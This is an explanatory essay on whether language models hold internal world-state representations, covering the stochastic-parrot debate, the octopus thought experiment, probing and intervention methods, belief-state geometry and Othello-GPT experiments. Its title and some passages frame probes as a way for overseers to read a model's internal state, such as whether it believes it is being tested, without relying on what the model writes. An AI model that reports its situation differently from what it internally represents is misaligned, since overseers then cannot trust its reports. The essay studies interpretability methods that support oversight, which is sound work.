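# What world-state representations inside language models imply for the stochastic-parrot debate and for AI monitoring

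## What the stochastic-parrot claim says and what a world-state representation is

A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next, given the text so far. Large ones power chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers disagree about what these programs learn from training. A model might learn only surface statistics, which are regularities in which words occur together, and contain nothing that corresponds to the things the words are about. Or it might also encode the world state, meaning the facts of a situation at a given moment, such as which piece stands on which square of a chessboard or where somebody in a story has left a key. A world-state representation is a pattern inside the program that varies with those facts and from which an observer can recover them.

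The disagreement matters in practice because companies run language models as agents that work for hours with little supervision. If an overseer could read a model's internal representation of its situation, such as whether it is handling real money or being tested, they would not have to rely on what the model writes about it.

The sceptical view is best known by the phrase "stochastic parrot", which people now use as a description, a slogan and a joke. The linguist Emily Bender (2024) used the phrase to give advice in *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) used it ironically in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and added a note after readers took the title for an insult to the models.

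### The 2021 passage and its four claims

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper mostly about the problems with building ever larger language models: their energy use and expense, training data that over-represents some groups, and fluent text for which nobody is accountable. They were discussing models such as BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3. They use the phrase while explaining why people take the output of such models for meaningful text. They argue that readers interpret a text by building a partial picture of whoever wrote it, even when nobody did, so its coherence is "in the eye of the beholder".

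The paragraph that follows contains four claims, which later argument has tended to run together:

- The world-model claim: the text that a language model generates is not grounded in "any model of the world".
- The intent claim: no communicative intent lies behind the text, and no model of the reader's state of mind.
- The meaning claim: the program combines linguistic forms "without any reference to meaning".
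- The mechanism claim: the program stitches together, "haphazardly", sequences of forms from its training data, going by probabilities of how they combine.

In support, Bender and colleagues say in the same passage that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and that the machine cannot do so. This supports the claim about intent but has no obvious bearing on whether a program could encode the position on a chessboard. For the other claims they rely on an earlier section, where they describe a language as a system of pairings of form and meaning and add that the training data are "only form". That argument comes from a 2020 paper by Bender and Alexander Koller, best known for a thought experiment about an octopus.

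Different evidence bears on each claim. A footnote in the 2021 paper proposes testing the intent claim by whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. Accountability is a fact about institutions, so no measurement inside a neural network will settle it. The meaning claim depends on a theory of meaning. Someone who thinks meaning requires contact with the things words refer to, or membership in a community of speakers, can accept any finding about a model's internals and still deny that the model has meaning.

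The mechanism claim has a weak and a strong reading. *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, a LessWrong essay that counts at least seven distinct claims under the "stochastic parrot" label, takes one of them to be that language models are high-order Markov chains, meaning tables of how often one symbol follows a given string of others, and rejects it. A commenter replied that the 2021 paper claimed only that a model predicts the likelihood of a token given its context. The reply looks right, since the paper contrasts older models, which looked back about five words at most, with the newer kind. Calling a model a Markov chain would settle little anyway, because any model with a fixed limit on how much text it can take in is formally a Markov chain of enormous order. What matters is how it computes the probabilities. The commenter's version is the weak reading, which is close to true by construction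 but explains very little. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this kind of move the "Re-description Fallacy", because saying that a model predicts the next token restates what it does and leaves open how. The strong reading is that the prediction relies on co-occurrence alone, with no internal state that tracks what the text is about. That could be false, and whether it is depends on the world-model claim.

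### Whether the world-model claim can be tested

Bender returned to the phrase "stochastic parrot" in May 2026, in a set of "frequently unasked questions". Bender argues there that the phrase is a description or metaphor, not an empirical hypothesis, and that nobody can therefore disprove it.

This seems fair about the phrase itself, since experiments do not refute metaphors. But the 2021 passage also says that the text certain programs produce is "not grounded in any model of the world", which is either true or false of a given program once someone specifies what would count as a model of the world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) read it this way in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. They cite the 2021 paper for the view that a network superficially mimics its training data, and then propose criteria that an experimenter could use to test that view. A commenter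 on the LessWrong essay makes a related distinction between a descriptive version of such claims, on which evidence bears, and a prescriptive version that makes language models incapable of using language by definition. Bender's 2026 statement is hard to classify as either.

Salvaggio (2026), an artist who writes about AI, defends the original sentence more carefully, going through the passage line by line and treating "any model of the world" as a separate claim. On this reading, the sentence is about what the generated text is grounded in, not everything the surrounding system may contain. Salvaggio allows that the text might be grounded in a model of the program's "own world", a closed system that reflects how people speak rather than how things are. A program given a live railway timetable can report whether a train has left, but it still receives that information as text, so in Salvaggio's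 view the timetable changes little about meaning.

Under this argument, a program might hold an internal model of some kind, and the dispute is then about the meaning claim. The argument also implies a requirement that experimenters ought to accept. To contradict the 2021 sentence, they have to show that the program's text depends on the information about the world inside it, not just that the information is there.

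Margaret Mitchell, who signed the 2021 paper as Shmargaret Shmitchell, narrowed the scope of the phrase in a 2026 post. *Hunting undead stochastic parrots* reports that Mitchell applies the phrase to language models but not to "AI systems". So a product that combines a language model with search, tools and stored memory is outside the claim, although the language model inside it is presumably still covered. It is less clear whether the claim covers a model after further training, for instance on human ratings of its answers. The commenter who defended the weak reading thinks that even this reading no longer applies to such models.

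AI systems now prove major open theorems. The 372 results that OpenAI released in October 2026 include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing problem in theoretical computer science (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). But success does not show how a system achieved it internally. Li and colleagues give a small example: a lookup table of move sequences could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe without containing anything one would want to call a model of the game.

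### How researchers look inside a model

Evidence about how a language model produces its output has to come from inside the program. The model receives text as tokens, which are short chunks from a fixed list, often a word or part of a word. The basic form of training is next-token prediction, in which the model assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next in some text. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal settings to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. The model turns input into output through a series of processing steps called layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the ones it receives, and the lists of numbers computed along the way are the model's activations.

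Researchers can test whether a language model represents the key's location in a story such as "Mia puts the key in the red box. Then she moves it to the blue box." They write thousands of such stories, run the model on each, and record one layer's activations at the final full stop. Then they train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the key's location from the activations, and test it on new stories. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations. Suppose the layer has three activations (real ones have thousands), with values a = (0.2, 1.5, −0.4) for the story above. The probe computes s = d·a + b and predicts "blue" if s is positive and "red" if it is negative. With weights d = (0, 2, 1) and b = −1, s = 3.0 − 0.4 − 1 = 1.6, so the probe predicts "blue".

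An intervention edits the activations while the model is running. Subtracting 0.64 times d from a gives (0.2, 0.22, −1.04), which has a probe score of −1.6, or "red". The researchers then run the remaining layers on the edited activations and have the model continue "The key is in the". If the model now favours "red", the edited pattern helps produce the answer.

Probes are the commonest kind of readout, the general word for any method that turns activations into a statement about what a model represents.

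### Decodable, used, coherent

A world state can be decodable from a model's activations without the model using it, and the model can use a world state that isn't coherent.

A state is decodable if a probe can recover it. Li and colleagues express this as the equation g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w), where w is the state of the world, α(w) is the text that reports it, f₁ is the layers up to the point of measurement, and φ(w) is the simple fact of interest, here the colour of the box. The model contains what they call a world model if some simple function g, usually linear, satisfies the equation, at least to a good approximation. The function g must be simple because a sufficiently complicated one could compute the fact itself instead of reading it from the model.

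Even with a simple g the result can be trivial, so they add two conditions. First, an equally simple function must not be able to recover the state from the raw input. In the story above, the box named last is the box with the key, so the probe may have found only the last colour word. A proper test would need stories in which the last box named is not always the one with the key. Second, the state should not be easy to read from the output. A probe that reads the activations just before the model produces "blue" may only be detecting the word the model is about to produce.

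A model may not use a state that can be decoded from its activations. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment you could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Li and colleagues point out that the world state might be carried by one part of the activations while the later layers use only the other part. Because a model has thousands of activations, some weighted sum of them will often match a simple fact that plays no role in what the model does.

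A model counts as using a state if editing that state changes the output as predicted. The standard example predates the parrot paper. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single unit whose activation tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When they fixed the unit at zero, the network wrote reviews that human readers judged negative, and when they fixed it at one, the reviews were judged positive. The unit explains only one aspect of the output, since it does not determine the next character. Li and colleagues expect that such partial explanations are all anyone will find in a system like ChatGPT. They mention that a later paper questioned the unit's role in prediction, with unclear results. A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a model may store the same information at several layers,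 and editing one layer can then leave the answer unchanged even though the model uses the state.

This is the standard to apply to the 2021 sentence, because that sentence is about what the text is grounded in. Monitoring is somewhat different, because an overseer could get some use from a state that is merely decodable, as long as the readout stays accurate in situations unlike those it was trained on.

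Encoded states are coherent if, taken together across situations, they obey the rules of the real environment. They should never place the key in two boxes at once. Two stories that move the key to the same place by different routes should lead to the same encoded state, and a further move should update that state correctly. The definition by Li and colleagues requires less, because it covers the current state of the world and leaves the effects of actions to later work.

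A model can use a state without being coherent in this sense. The representation may work only for one kind of text, which Li and colleagues call a local world model and suspect is the most that general-purpose systems will offer. Or it may work alongside shortcuts. They note that a network trained on moves in the board game Othello relies on brittle rules of thumb as well as on its internal board. Such mixed findings contradict the denial of "any model of the world" if it is taken literally, but they support much of what sceptics expected about how these systems fail. The failures alone do not show that a model has no state. Millière and Buckner point out that researchers routinely attribute human errors to lapses of memory or attention rather than to a lack of the underlying ability, and that some errors by language models may deserve the same treatment, though this explanation needs its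 own evidence.

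## Arguments about what can be learned from text alone

Some researchers think that no measurement inside a model trained only on text could find meaning, because nothing in the training data could have put it there. Others agree that the model only learns to predict text, but argue that predicting it well enough requires keeping track of whatever produced it.

### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut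 catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus has no idea what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it repeats something B used to say at similar moments, "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus's response would reveal that it isn't B.

The argument behind the story has three premises:

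- Meaning relates linguistic form to something outside language. Bender and Koller define it as a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that speakers can use e to evoke. To understand e is to recover i from it.
- The training data of a language model contain only form, such as marks on a page or their digital equivalents.
- Form alone does not carry enough signal to learn M, or to learn the conventional meanings that help a listener get from e to i.

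It follows that a system trained only on text does not learn meaning, however much text it gets.

Bender and Koller also predict that the octopus's use of language would eventually diverge from that of somebody who knows what the words are about. They tried the bear message on GPT-2, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chat assistants give sensible advice, which is evidence against the prediction, although these systems have learned from more than raw text. The sensible advice is much weaker evidence against Bender and Koller's claim about meaning. They suggested that if systems trained on unpaired text in two languages came to translate as well as systems trained on actual translations, perhaps accurate translation does not require understanding. If every success can be explained this way, it is hard to see what performance could count as evidence of meaning,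 so the argument has to be judged on its premises.

### Whether meaning requires reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the first premise. Some expressions, such as "perpetual motion machine", have meaning but nothing to refer to. Even when referents exist, they often don't determine the meaning. A country could make its postage stamps out of clear glass or make them larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. People didn't learn the term from such cases, but they can recognise them because they know that, roughly, you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that somebody delivers the letter. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning mostly from its relations to other concepts. The octopus lacks part of the role of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like, much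 as people who don't know that water is H₂O lack part of the role of "water".

Text could carry these roles because people's concepts produced the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring them from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They also mention that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a many-dimensional dynamical system from a record of a single variable. These are only analogies, and such reconstruction isn't always possible, but they make it less obvious that a narrow stream of symbols can't be used to learn about its source.

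Bender and Koller anticipated this argument and answered that a relation between form and some kind of "deep syntax" isn't meaning, because it leaves out what people use language for. The disagreement is partly about the word "meaning". But if meaning lies in how a system's internal states relate to each other, as Piantadosi and Hill argue, nobody can rule it out from the training data without examining those states. The survey paper *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes a similar position to the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick. It also reports that about half of the language-processing researchers polled in 2022 agreed that a text-only model could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

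### Where reference comes from

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that meaning needs reference but dispute the second premise. Suppose that ants crawling through sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and your friend Luke texts you the same sentence. Luke has heard of the mathematician Peano only once, in a short article that wrongly credited him with Gödel's proof. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, even though the one substantive thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Luke's word refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name goes back to the man himself.

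The text that a language model learns from has the same history. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore see its training data as forms that people have used to refer to things, rather than bare forms. They suggest this may be enough for the model's own words to refer, even if the model has no access to that history, but they do not claim to have proved it. It remains open whether a language model belongs to the speech community in the relevant sense, and whether it needs some implicit intention to use words as the community does. Their closing example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with a text screen as the only contact. Most people would probably grant that Izzy can refer to Peano. But Izzy is human, so the example assumes the capacity for intention that is in doubt for a language model.

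The objection is also narrower than the octopus argument. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words refer to things, whereas Bender and Koller ask whether the model could learn the relation between words and things. The octopus's word "coconut" might therefore refer to coconuts even if the octopus couldn't pick one out.

If history fixes reference, no probe can detect what a model's words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen use Hilary Putnam's example of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid its people call "water" has a different chemical make-up. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets could have had the same beliefs while referring to different liquids. Two language models, one trained on each planet's texts from that period, could likewise have identical activations while their words referred to different liquids.

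### What form can reveal

The third premise is the easiest to make precise. Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the Java code on GitHub and then asking it to run a program. They call the request ridiculous because the code does not include the results of running it. Critics pointed out that public code contains many tests, such as `assert x == 3`, which record what the code should produce. Bender and Koller accept that such tests provide partial grounding, but say that the developers would have to equip the learner to recognise them.

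In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out what a learner could achieve with tests of this kind. Their learner can check whether any two expressions have the same value in any context, which is far more help than real text offers. It succeeds if it can give every expression a code so that a fixed procedure can tell from any two codes whether the expressions are equal in a given context.

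The learner succeeds when every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, stops at the first one that has the same value as the expression, and uses that string's position as the code. In simple arithmetic, "2+6" and "4+4" therefore get the same code.

When an expression's value can change with context, as it does for variables and pronouns, the learner's task can be impossible. Merrill and colleagues construct a set of small programs that share a fixed, unknown threshold M. Each program contains a number n and a function `leq()`, which returns True if n is less than M. The learner has to find out whether `leq()` and True are equal in every program. Suppose it asks about values of n up to 1,000 and the answer is always yes. M could still be infinite, which would make them equal in every program, or 1,001, which would not. The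 learner has to stop asking at some point, and a finite M could always lie beyond the values it has checked.

This is an impossibility result, but it seems to depend more on the evidence being finite than on its being text. A learner who could run these programs and see what they print, but could not look up M, would still be unable to determine M after any number of runs. The definition also allows no errors. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has a known upper limit, a search that keeps halving the range finds M in roughly log n questions. They make no strong claim about natural language, though they expect it to be harder than code.

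Even in the positive result, the learner learns only which expressions are equivalent. It can know that "2+6" and "8" are equivalent without knowing what either stands for. So the third premise holds if meaning requires picking out things in the world, but it fails, at least for simple languages, if the question is whether form can reveal the structure of what people are talking about.

### Models that also learn from images

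Most leading models no longer learn from text alone. Bender and Koller conceded in 2020 that a system also trained on grounding data, such as photographs paired with text, could conceivably learn meaning, to the extent that those data represent what speakers intend to communicate.

The concession covers today's multimodal models, which take in images as well as text. One of the 2020 thought experiments involved a model trained on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photographs. That model would have no way to say how many dogs in a new picture are jumping. A model trained on photographs with captions can answer such questions, so the second premise is false of multimodal models. The link between words and the world may still be weak, because these models connect words to arrays of pixels, and a caption reveals little about why someone wrote it. Many words, such as "treaty" or "Thursday",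 also have no distinctive look. Even so, the dispute about these models is now over how much grounding they have. The octopus argument applies in full only to models trained only on symbols, including the small ones that researchers train on game moves.

### The crow at the window

*Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient by the computer scientist Kenneth Li, tells a different animal story. Two friends play Othello, a game in which players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid. They speak only to call out their moves. A crow outside the window can hear them but cannot see the board. After many games, it begins to call out moves of its own, almost all of them legal.

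The crow may only have learned which calls tend to follow which. But one day a player cleaning the windowsill finds two kinds of birdseed laid out in a grid that matches the final position of the previous game. During the next game, the crow nudges a seed into place after each move and looks over the seeds before making a call. The other player distracts it and rearranges them. When the crow looks back, it calls a move that is legal only in the rearranged position.

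Reading the position off the seeds corresponds to probing a model's activations, and rearranging the seeds corresponds to intervening on those activations. Of the four claims in the 2021 parrot passage, the story is relevant to the world-model claim and to the strong reading of the mechanism claim, on which the program relies on co-occurrence alone. It is not relevant to the meaning or intent claims. Li declines to say whether the crow "understands" anything and adds that it may have no idea what winning is. The story is not evidence that such crows exist, but it does specify what someone would have to find to show that they do. It is also compatible with the octopus story, since an octopus that has never seen a coconut could still use pebbles to map the islands.

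### The argument from prediction

The theory of optimal prediction gives a reason why learning to predict moves might lead to a record of the board. In a simpler case, somebody writes one letter in a diary each day: U if they carried an umbrella, N if not. The weather is either wet or dry, and each day it stays as it was the day before with probability 0.9. The writer carries the umbrella with probability 0.8 on wet days and 0.2 on dry days. A program sees only the letters and has to predict the next one.

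Before the first letter, wet and dry are equally likely. The first letter is U, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the first day was wet is (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. The weather may change overnight, so the probability that the second day is wet is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The probability that the second letter is U is then 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. Repeating these steps gives the following values.

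| Letters so far | Probability that the next day is wet | Probability that the next letter is U |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| U | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| U, U | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| N, U | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| U, N | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The probability of wet weather, inferred from the diary so far, summarizes everything in the diary that helps predict later letters, although the diary never mentions the weather. The last letter alone is not enough, because the sequences "U, U" and "N, U" both end in U but require different predictions.

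For any number of hidden states, the update after symbol x is η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**), where η lists the current probabilities of the states and η′ lists the new ones. The entry in row i and column j of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the process, when in state i, produces x and moves to state j. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾, and dividing by that total makes the new probabilities sum to one. In the diary, the letter U turns (0.5, 0.5) into (0.37, 0.13), and dividing by the total of 0.5 gives (0.74, 0.26).

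A perfect predictor must distinguish two histories if their possible futures differ, but otherwise it need not. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give an example where two histories lead to the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for the one after it. A process repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit, and a predictor starts somewhere in the middle. If it has seen 0, 1, the next symbol must be the random bit, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. If it has seen 1, 0, it cannot yet tell where in the pattern it is, and 0 and 1 are again equally likely. But if the next symbol is 0, the symbol after that is certain to be 0 following the first history and 1 following the second. A predictor that treated the two histories as the same could not make both predictions. It can, however, treat 0, 1 and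 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 as the same, because the next symbol after either is a random bit and the pattern then repeats.

In a game like Othello, where the players hide nothing, the board position determines how the game can continue. Perfect prediction therefore requires tracking the board. Trained models can fall short of this, for instance by treating different boards as the same when they allow the same legal next moves.

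The argument shows which histories a predictor must distinguish, but not how it does so. A table listing every possible diary with its correct prediction would work as well as tracking the probability of wet weather. The table doubles in size with each extra day, however. A limit on program size therefore favors the shorter description, but whether training finds it is an empirical question.

### Belief states inside transformers

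Shai and colleagues tested this on small transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. They call the list of probabilities η a belief state, a technical term that doesn't imply a mind. One of their processes has three hidden states and produces strings of the letters A, B and C. Each belief state is therefore three numbers that sum to one, and it corresponds to a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. The belief states for all possible inputs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

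They trained a transformer on the strings alone, recorded its final activations (64 numbers for each position in the text), and fitted a linear map from those numbers to the correct belief states. The mapped points reproduced the fractal. The pattern appeared gradually over training, and it persisted when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they kept the fractal but shuffled which input went with which point, the mapped points clustered at the centre of the triangle, so the map was not simply imposing the shape.

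In this process, however, the next-letter probabilities have much the same geometry as the belief states. A probe on the final activations may therefore be detecting little more than the coming output, which doesn't count as a world model under Li and colleagues' definition. Another experiment better separates belief states from next-output predictions. Its process repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Many of the process's 36 belief states call for the same next-bit prediction. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between belief states in the network's activations. These closely matched the true distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and matched the distances between next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The full pattern appeared only when they combined the activations of all the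 layers.

The theory applies strictly to networks that read one symbol at a time and carry a state forward, because that state is their only record of the past. A transformer can look back over the text at every step. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers is much less obvious, and treat it as a hypothesis that their results support. They did not test whether the network uses the belief states, so their results show only that the states can be decoded. Their processes had at most five hidden states and three symbols. For natural language, the belief state would have far more dimensions than the activations, so a model could hold only a compressed version, and the theory does not yet predict what that version would keep.

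Shai's research organisation, Simplex (2025), has since extended the idea to text from mixed sources. A reader who doesn't know whether a passage comes from Wikipedia, Reddit or a Python file has to infer the source as well as its current state. Simplex trained networks on sequences from 29 coins with different biases. When the coin was fair, the networks' predictions first got worse, because a few early heads suggested a biased coin, and then recovered, as the theory predicts. If this carries over to large models, predicting a text involves inferring what kind of situation it comes from.

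### Which statistics shape the geometry

A predictor could keep the information it needs to predict the whole future, or only what it needs for the next step. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) compares the two. A walker on a square grid takes 20 steps, each left, right, up or down, and must finish on a set square. Small transformers see up to eight of the moves and learn to predict the next one. The walker's position and the number of steps taken are enough to predict the whole remaining walk, but predicting only the next step requires less information. In one version, obstacles make the next-step probabilities identical on three squares, so a next-step predictor could treat them as one.

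The trained transformers represented the walker's average movement separately from the number of steps. Their first operation is attention, which combines information from earlier positions in the sequence. Just after it, three numbers accounted for 86% to 99% of the variation in the activations: the average horizontal movement per step, the average vertical movement per step, and the logarithm of the number of steps. Attention weighted all the earlier moves about equally, and each move contributed a vector for its direction. After right, right, up, for example, the average movement is (2/3, 1/3), and multiplying it by three steps gives the walker's position, (2, 1).

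The networks converted this into probabilities for the next step only later. Networks trained on different versions of the task, such as returning to the start or reaching either of two endpoints, had nearly the same geometry after attention, with a similarity of 0.95 to 0.97 (1 means identical). The similarity dropped after the next stage of processing, in one comparison from 0.82 to 0.43.

The study also trained 60 recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time. They predicted as well as the transformers, and probes could recover the walker's position from them, but it was mixed in with other information and never formed a separate stage. The study attributes the transformers' tidy map, including the detail that the next step doesn't need, to how little computation attention needs to take an average. So the prediction task determines what a perfect predictor has to track, and the architecture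 affects how easy that information is to find. These results come from a toy domain, and the study did not test the networks on walks unlike those they had trained on.

### Statistics that depend on a hidden state

When the statistics of a text depend on a hidden state, learning them well can amount to tracking that state. In the grid example, a simple average over the symbols in a sequence gives the walker's position. In the diary example, the number that best predicts the letters is the probability of wet weather. Showing that a model "only" learned statistics therefore does not show that it lacks a world model. Whether a given language model has learned the statistics well enough, and for which parts of the world, is a separate question.

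These results don't settle what the network's activations refer to. Suppose the diary's hidden state were the writer's mood instead of the weather, with the same probabilities. The letters would have the same statistics and a network trained on them could have the same activations, so nothing inside the network would make those activations about weather rather than mood. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same sequences. Under the stricter definition in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026), a state that merely encodes regularities in data is not yet a representation, because the system's own organisation must also be able to register the state as wrong. If the network gives wet weather a probability of 0.84 on a dry day, an observer can see the mismatch, but the experiments on belief states don't show that the network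 can.

World-state representations bear even less directly on the claim about intent. Millière and Buckner distinguish what an expression conventionally means from what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and a system could track the weather perfectly without intending to tell anyone about it. Piantadosi and Hill think language models probably plan their utterances in some implicit way, which researchers could in principle look for inside a network. Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that such planning would not be enough, because committing yourself to a statement means having a standing among people who can challenge you and hold you to it.

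## Experiments on models trained on board-game moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves and looked for a representation of the board in its activations. The approach goes back to 2021, when Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on chess moves. They argued from its predictions that it was tracking the board, but they did not examine its activations. The current debate about world-state representations largely began with Othello-GPT, and researchers are still publishing analyses of it.

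### Training on moves alone

The Othello board has 64 squares, and a game starts with four discs on the centre squares. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The player then turns over the trapped discs.

Othello-GPT receives each game as a list of squares, one token per move. The vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each of the board's 64 squares except the four in the centre, which are occupied from the start. The tokens are arbitrary labels, and nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to C5, that there are two players, or that discs change colour. The network has eight layers, each with 512 activations per move, and its weights are random before training.

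Li and colleagues trained one version of their model on about 112,000 games between human players and another on 20 million games in which a program picked legal moves at random. The random games contain no strategy, so the best possible prediction is to divide the probability equally among the legal moves. The task is therefore to work out which moves are legal.

On new games, the network trained on random games gave the highest probability to an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on human games and 93.29% for an untrained network. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) used a stricter measure, the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves. This total stays low for most of the game but rises to about 7% near the end.

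To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million random games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on games it had never seen was still only 0.02%, which rules out recall of whole transcripts. The network could still have been using some summary of the transcripts that falls short of representing the board, so the researchers examined its internal activations.

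### A square that no transcript mentions

An example shows what the network has to work out. Standard Othello notation uses letters for columns and numbers for rows, counted from the top. White starts with discs on D4 and E5, and Black with discs on E4 and D5.

Black opens with D3. The white disc on D4 now lies between black discs on D3 and D5, so it turns black. White replies with C3. The D4 disc now lies diagonally between white discs on C3 and E5, so it turns white again.

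After the transcript "D3, C3", Black's legal moves are B3, C4, E6 and F5. If D4 had stayed black, the legal moves would have been B2, B3, E6, F5 and F6. The colour of D4 therefore determines whether B2, C4 and F6 are legal. But D4 is a centre square, so it has no token and does not appear in any of the 20 million transcripts.

The first two moves in Othello can be played in only twelve ways, so a network could memorise the legal moves that follow each one. Memorisation is infeasible thirty moves into a game because there are too many possible sequences. By then, the disc on D4 may have changed colour many times, each time because of a move on another square.

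### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues trained 64 probes, one per square, to classify the square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly on the network trained on random games, where their lowest error rate was 20.4%, not much lower than the 26.7% they reached on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which are small two-layer networks, did far better on the trained network. At the seventh layer, they misclassified 1.7% of squares in the trained network and 26.2% in the untrained one.

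The untrained network is a useful control because it passes on information about the moves in scrambled form. If the nonlinear probes could compute the board state from the moves by themselves, they would probably have done better on the untrained network. Still, a two-layer probe is not the simple function that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's later definition of a world model requires, and some doubt remained about how much of the board state the probe was computing itself.

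In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) removed most of that doubt by labelling each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black, white or empty. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy.

In the example, the disc on D3 is black throughout, but it is "yours" when White is about to move and "mine" when Black is. The rules are the same for both players, so a network that encodes the board this way can use one procedure to find legal moves for either.

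It also explains why linear probes for black and white failed. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if not, and let t be 1 if that player is Black and −1 if White. A disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. Suppose a linear probe computes a score s = pm + qt + r, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The scores for the two black cases, where (m, t) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), add up to 2r, so r has to be positive. The scores for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), also add up to 2r, so r has to be negative. Since r can't be both, no choice of weights works. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by t, which is probably what the original probes did.

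This result matters for monitoring models. The activations represented the board in a simple form, but a probe that seemed sensible missed it because the researchers had chosen categories that the network did not use.

High accuracy can also mislead in the other direction, if much of the answer is easy to get from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured this for Othello-GPT by training classifiers on a bare record of the moves. The record included whether anyone had played on a square, which player, and how long ago, but not which discs had been flipped. The classifiers were right about 80% of squares.

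| Method of predicting a square's state | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always guessing "empty" (Garg) | 46% |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty (Nanda and colleagues) | 75% |
| Record of the moves, ignoring flips (Garg) | 80% |
| Nonlinear probe for black, white or empty (Li and colleagues) | 98.3% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty (Nanda and colleagues) | 99.6% |

The linear black-and-white probe therefore provides no information beyond who played where, but the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" does. In Garg's own replication, the second probe closed 92% of the gap between the accuracy achievable from the move record alone and perfect accuracy. That gap consists entirely of the effects of flips. The network must have computed those effects, since neither the tokens nor a weighted sum of activations could easily supply them.

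Nanda and colleagues also found some evidence of how the network tracks the board. Some of its attention heads attend only to every second move, and so only to one player's moves. Linear probes could also identify which discs the latest move had flipped.

A set of linear probes treats the board as 192 separate facts, three for each square. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that these facts share a common structure. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each of the labels mine, yours and empty. It computes a matrix B from the activations and scores each pairing of square and label with the product r × B × f. All 64 squares use the same three label vectors, so "C3 is mine" and "D4 is mine" have a component in common. This probe reached 99% accuracy with just over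 half as many parameters as the linear probes. The result suggests that the network represents the board more as a set of squares that can each hold one of three labels than as a list of unrelated facts.

### Editing the board

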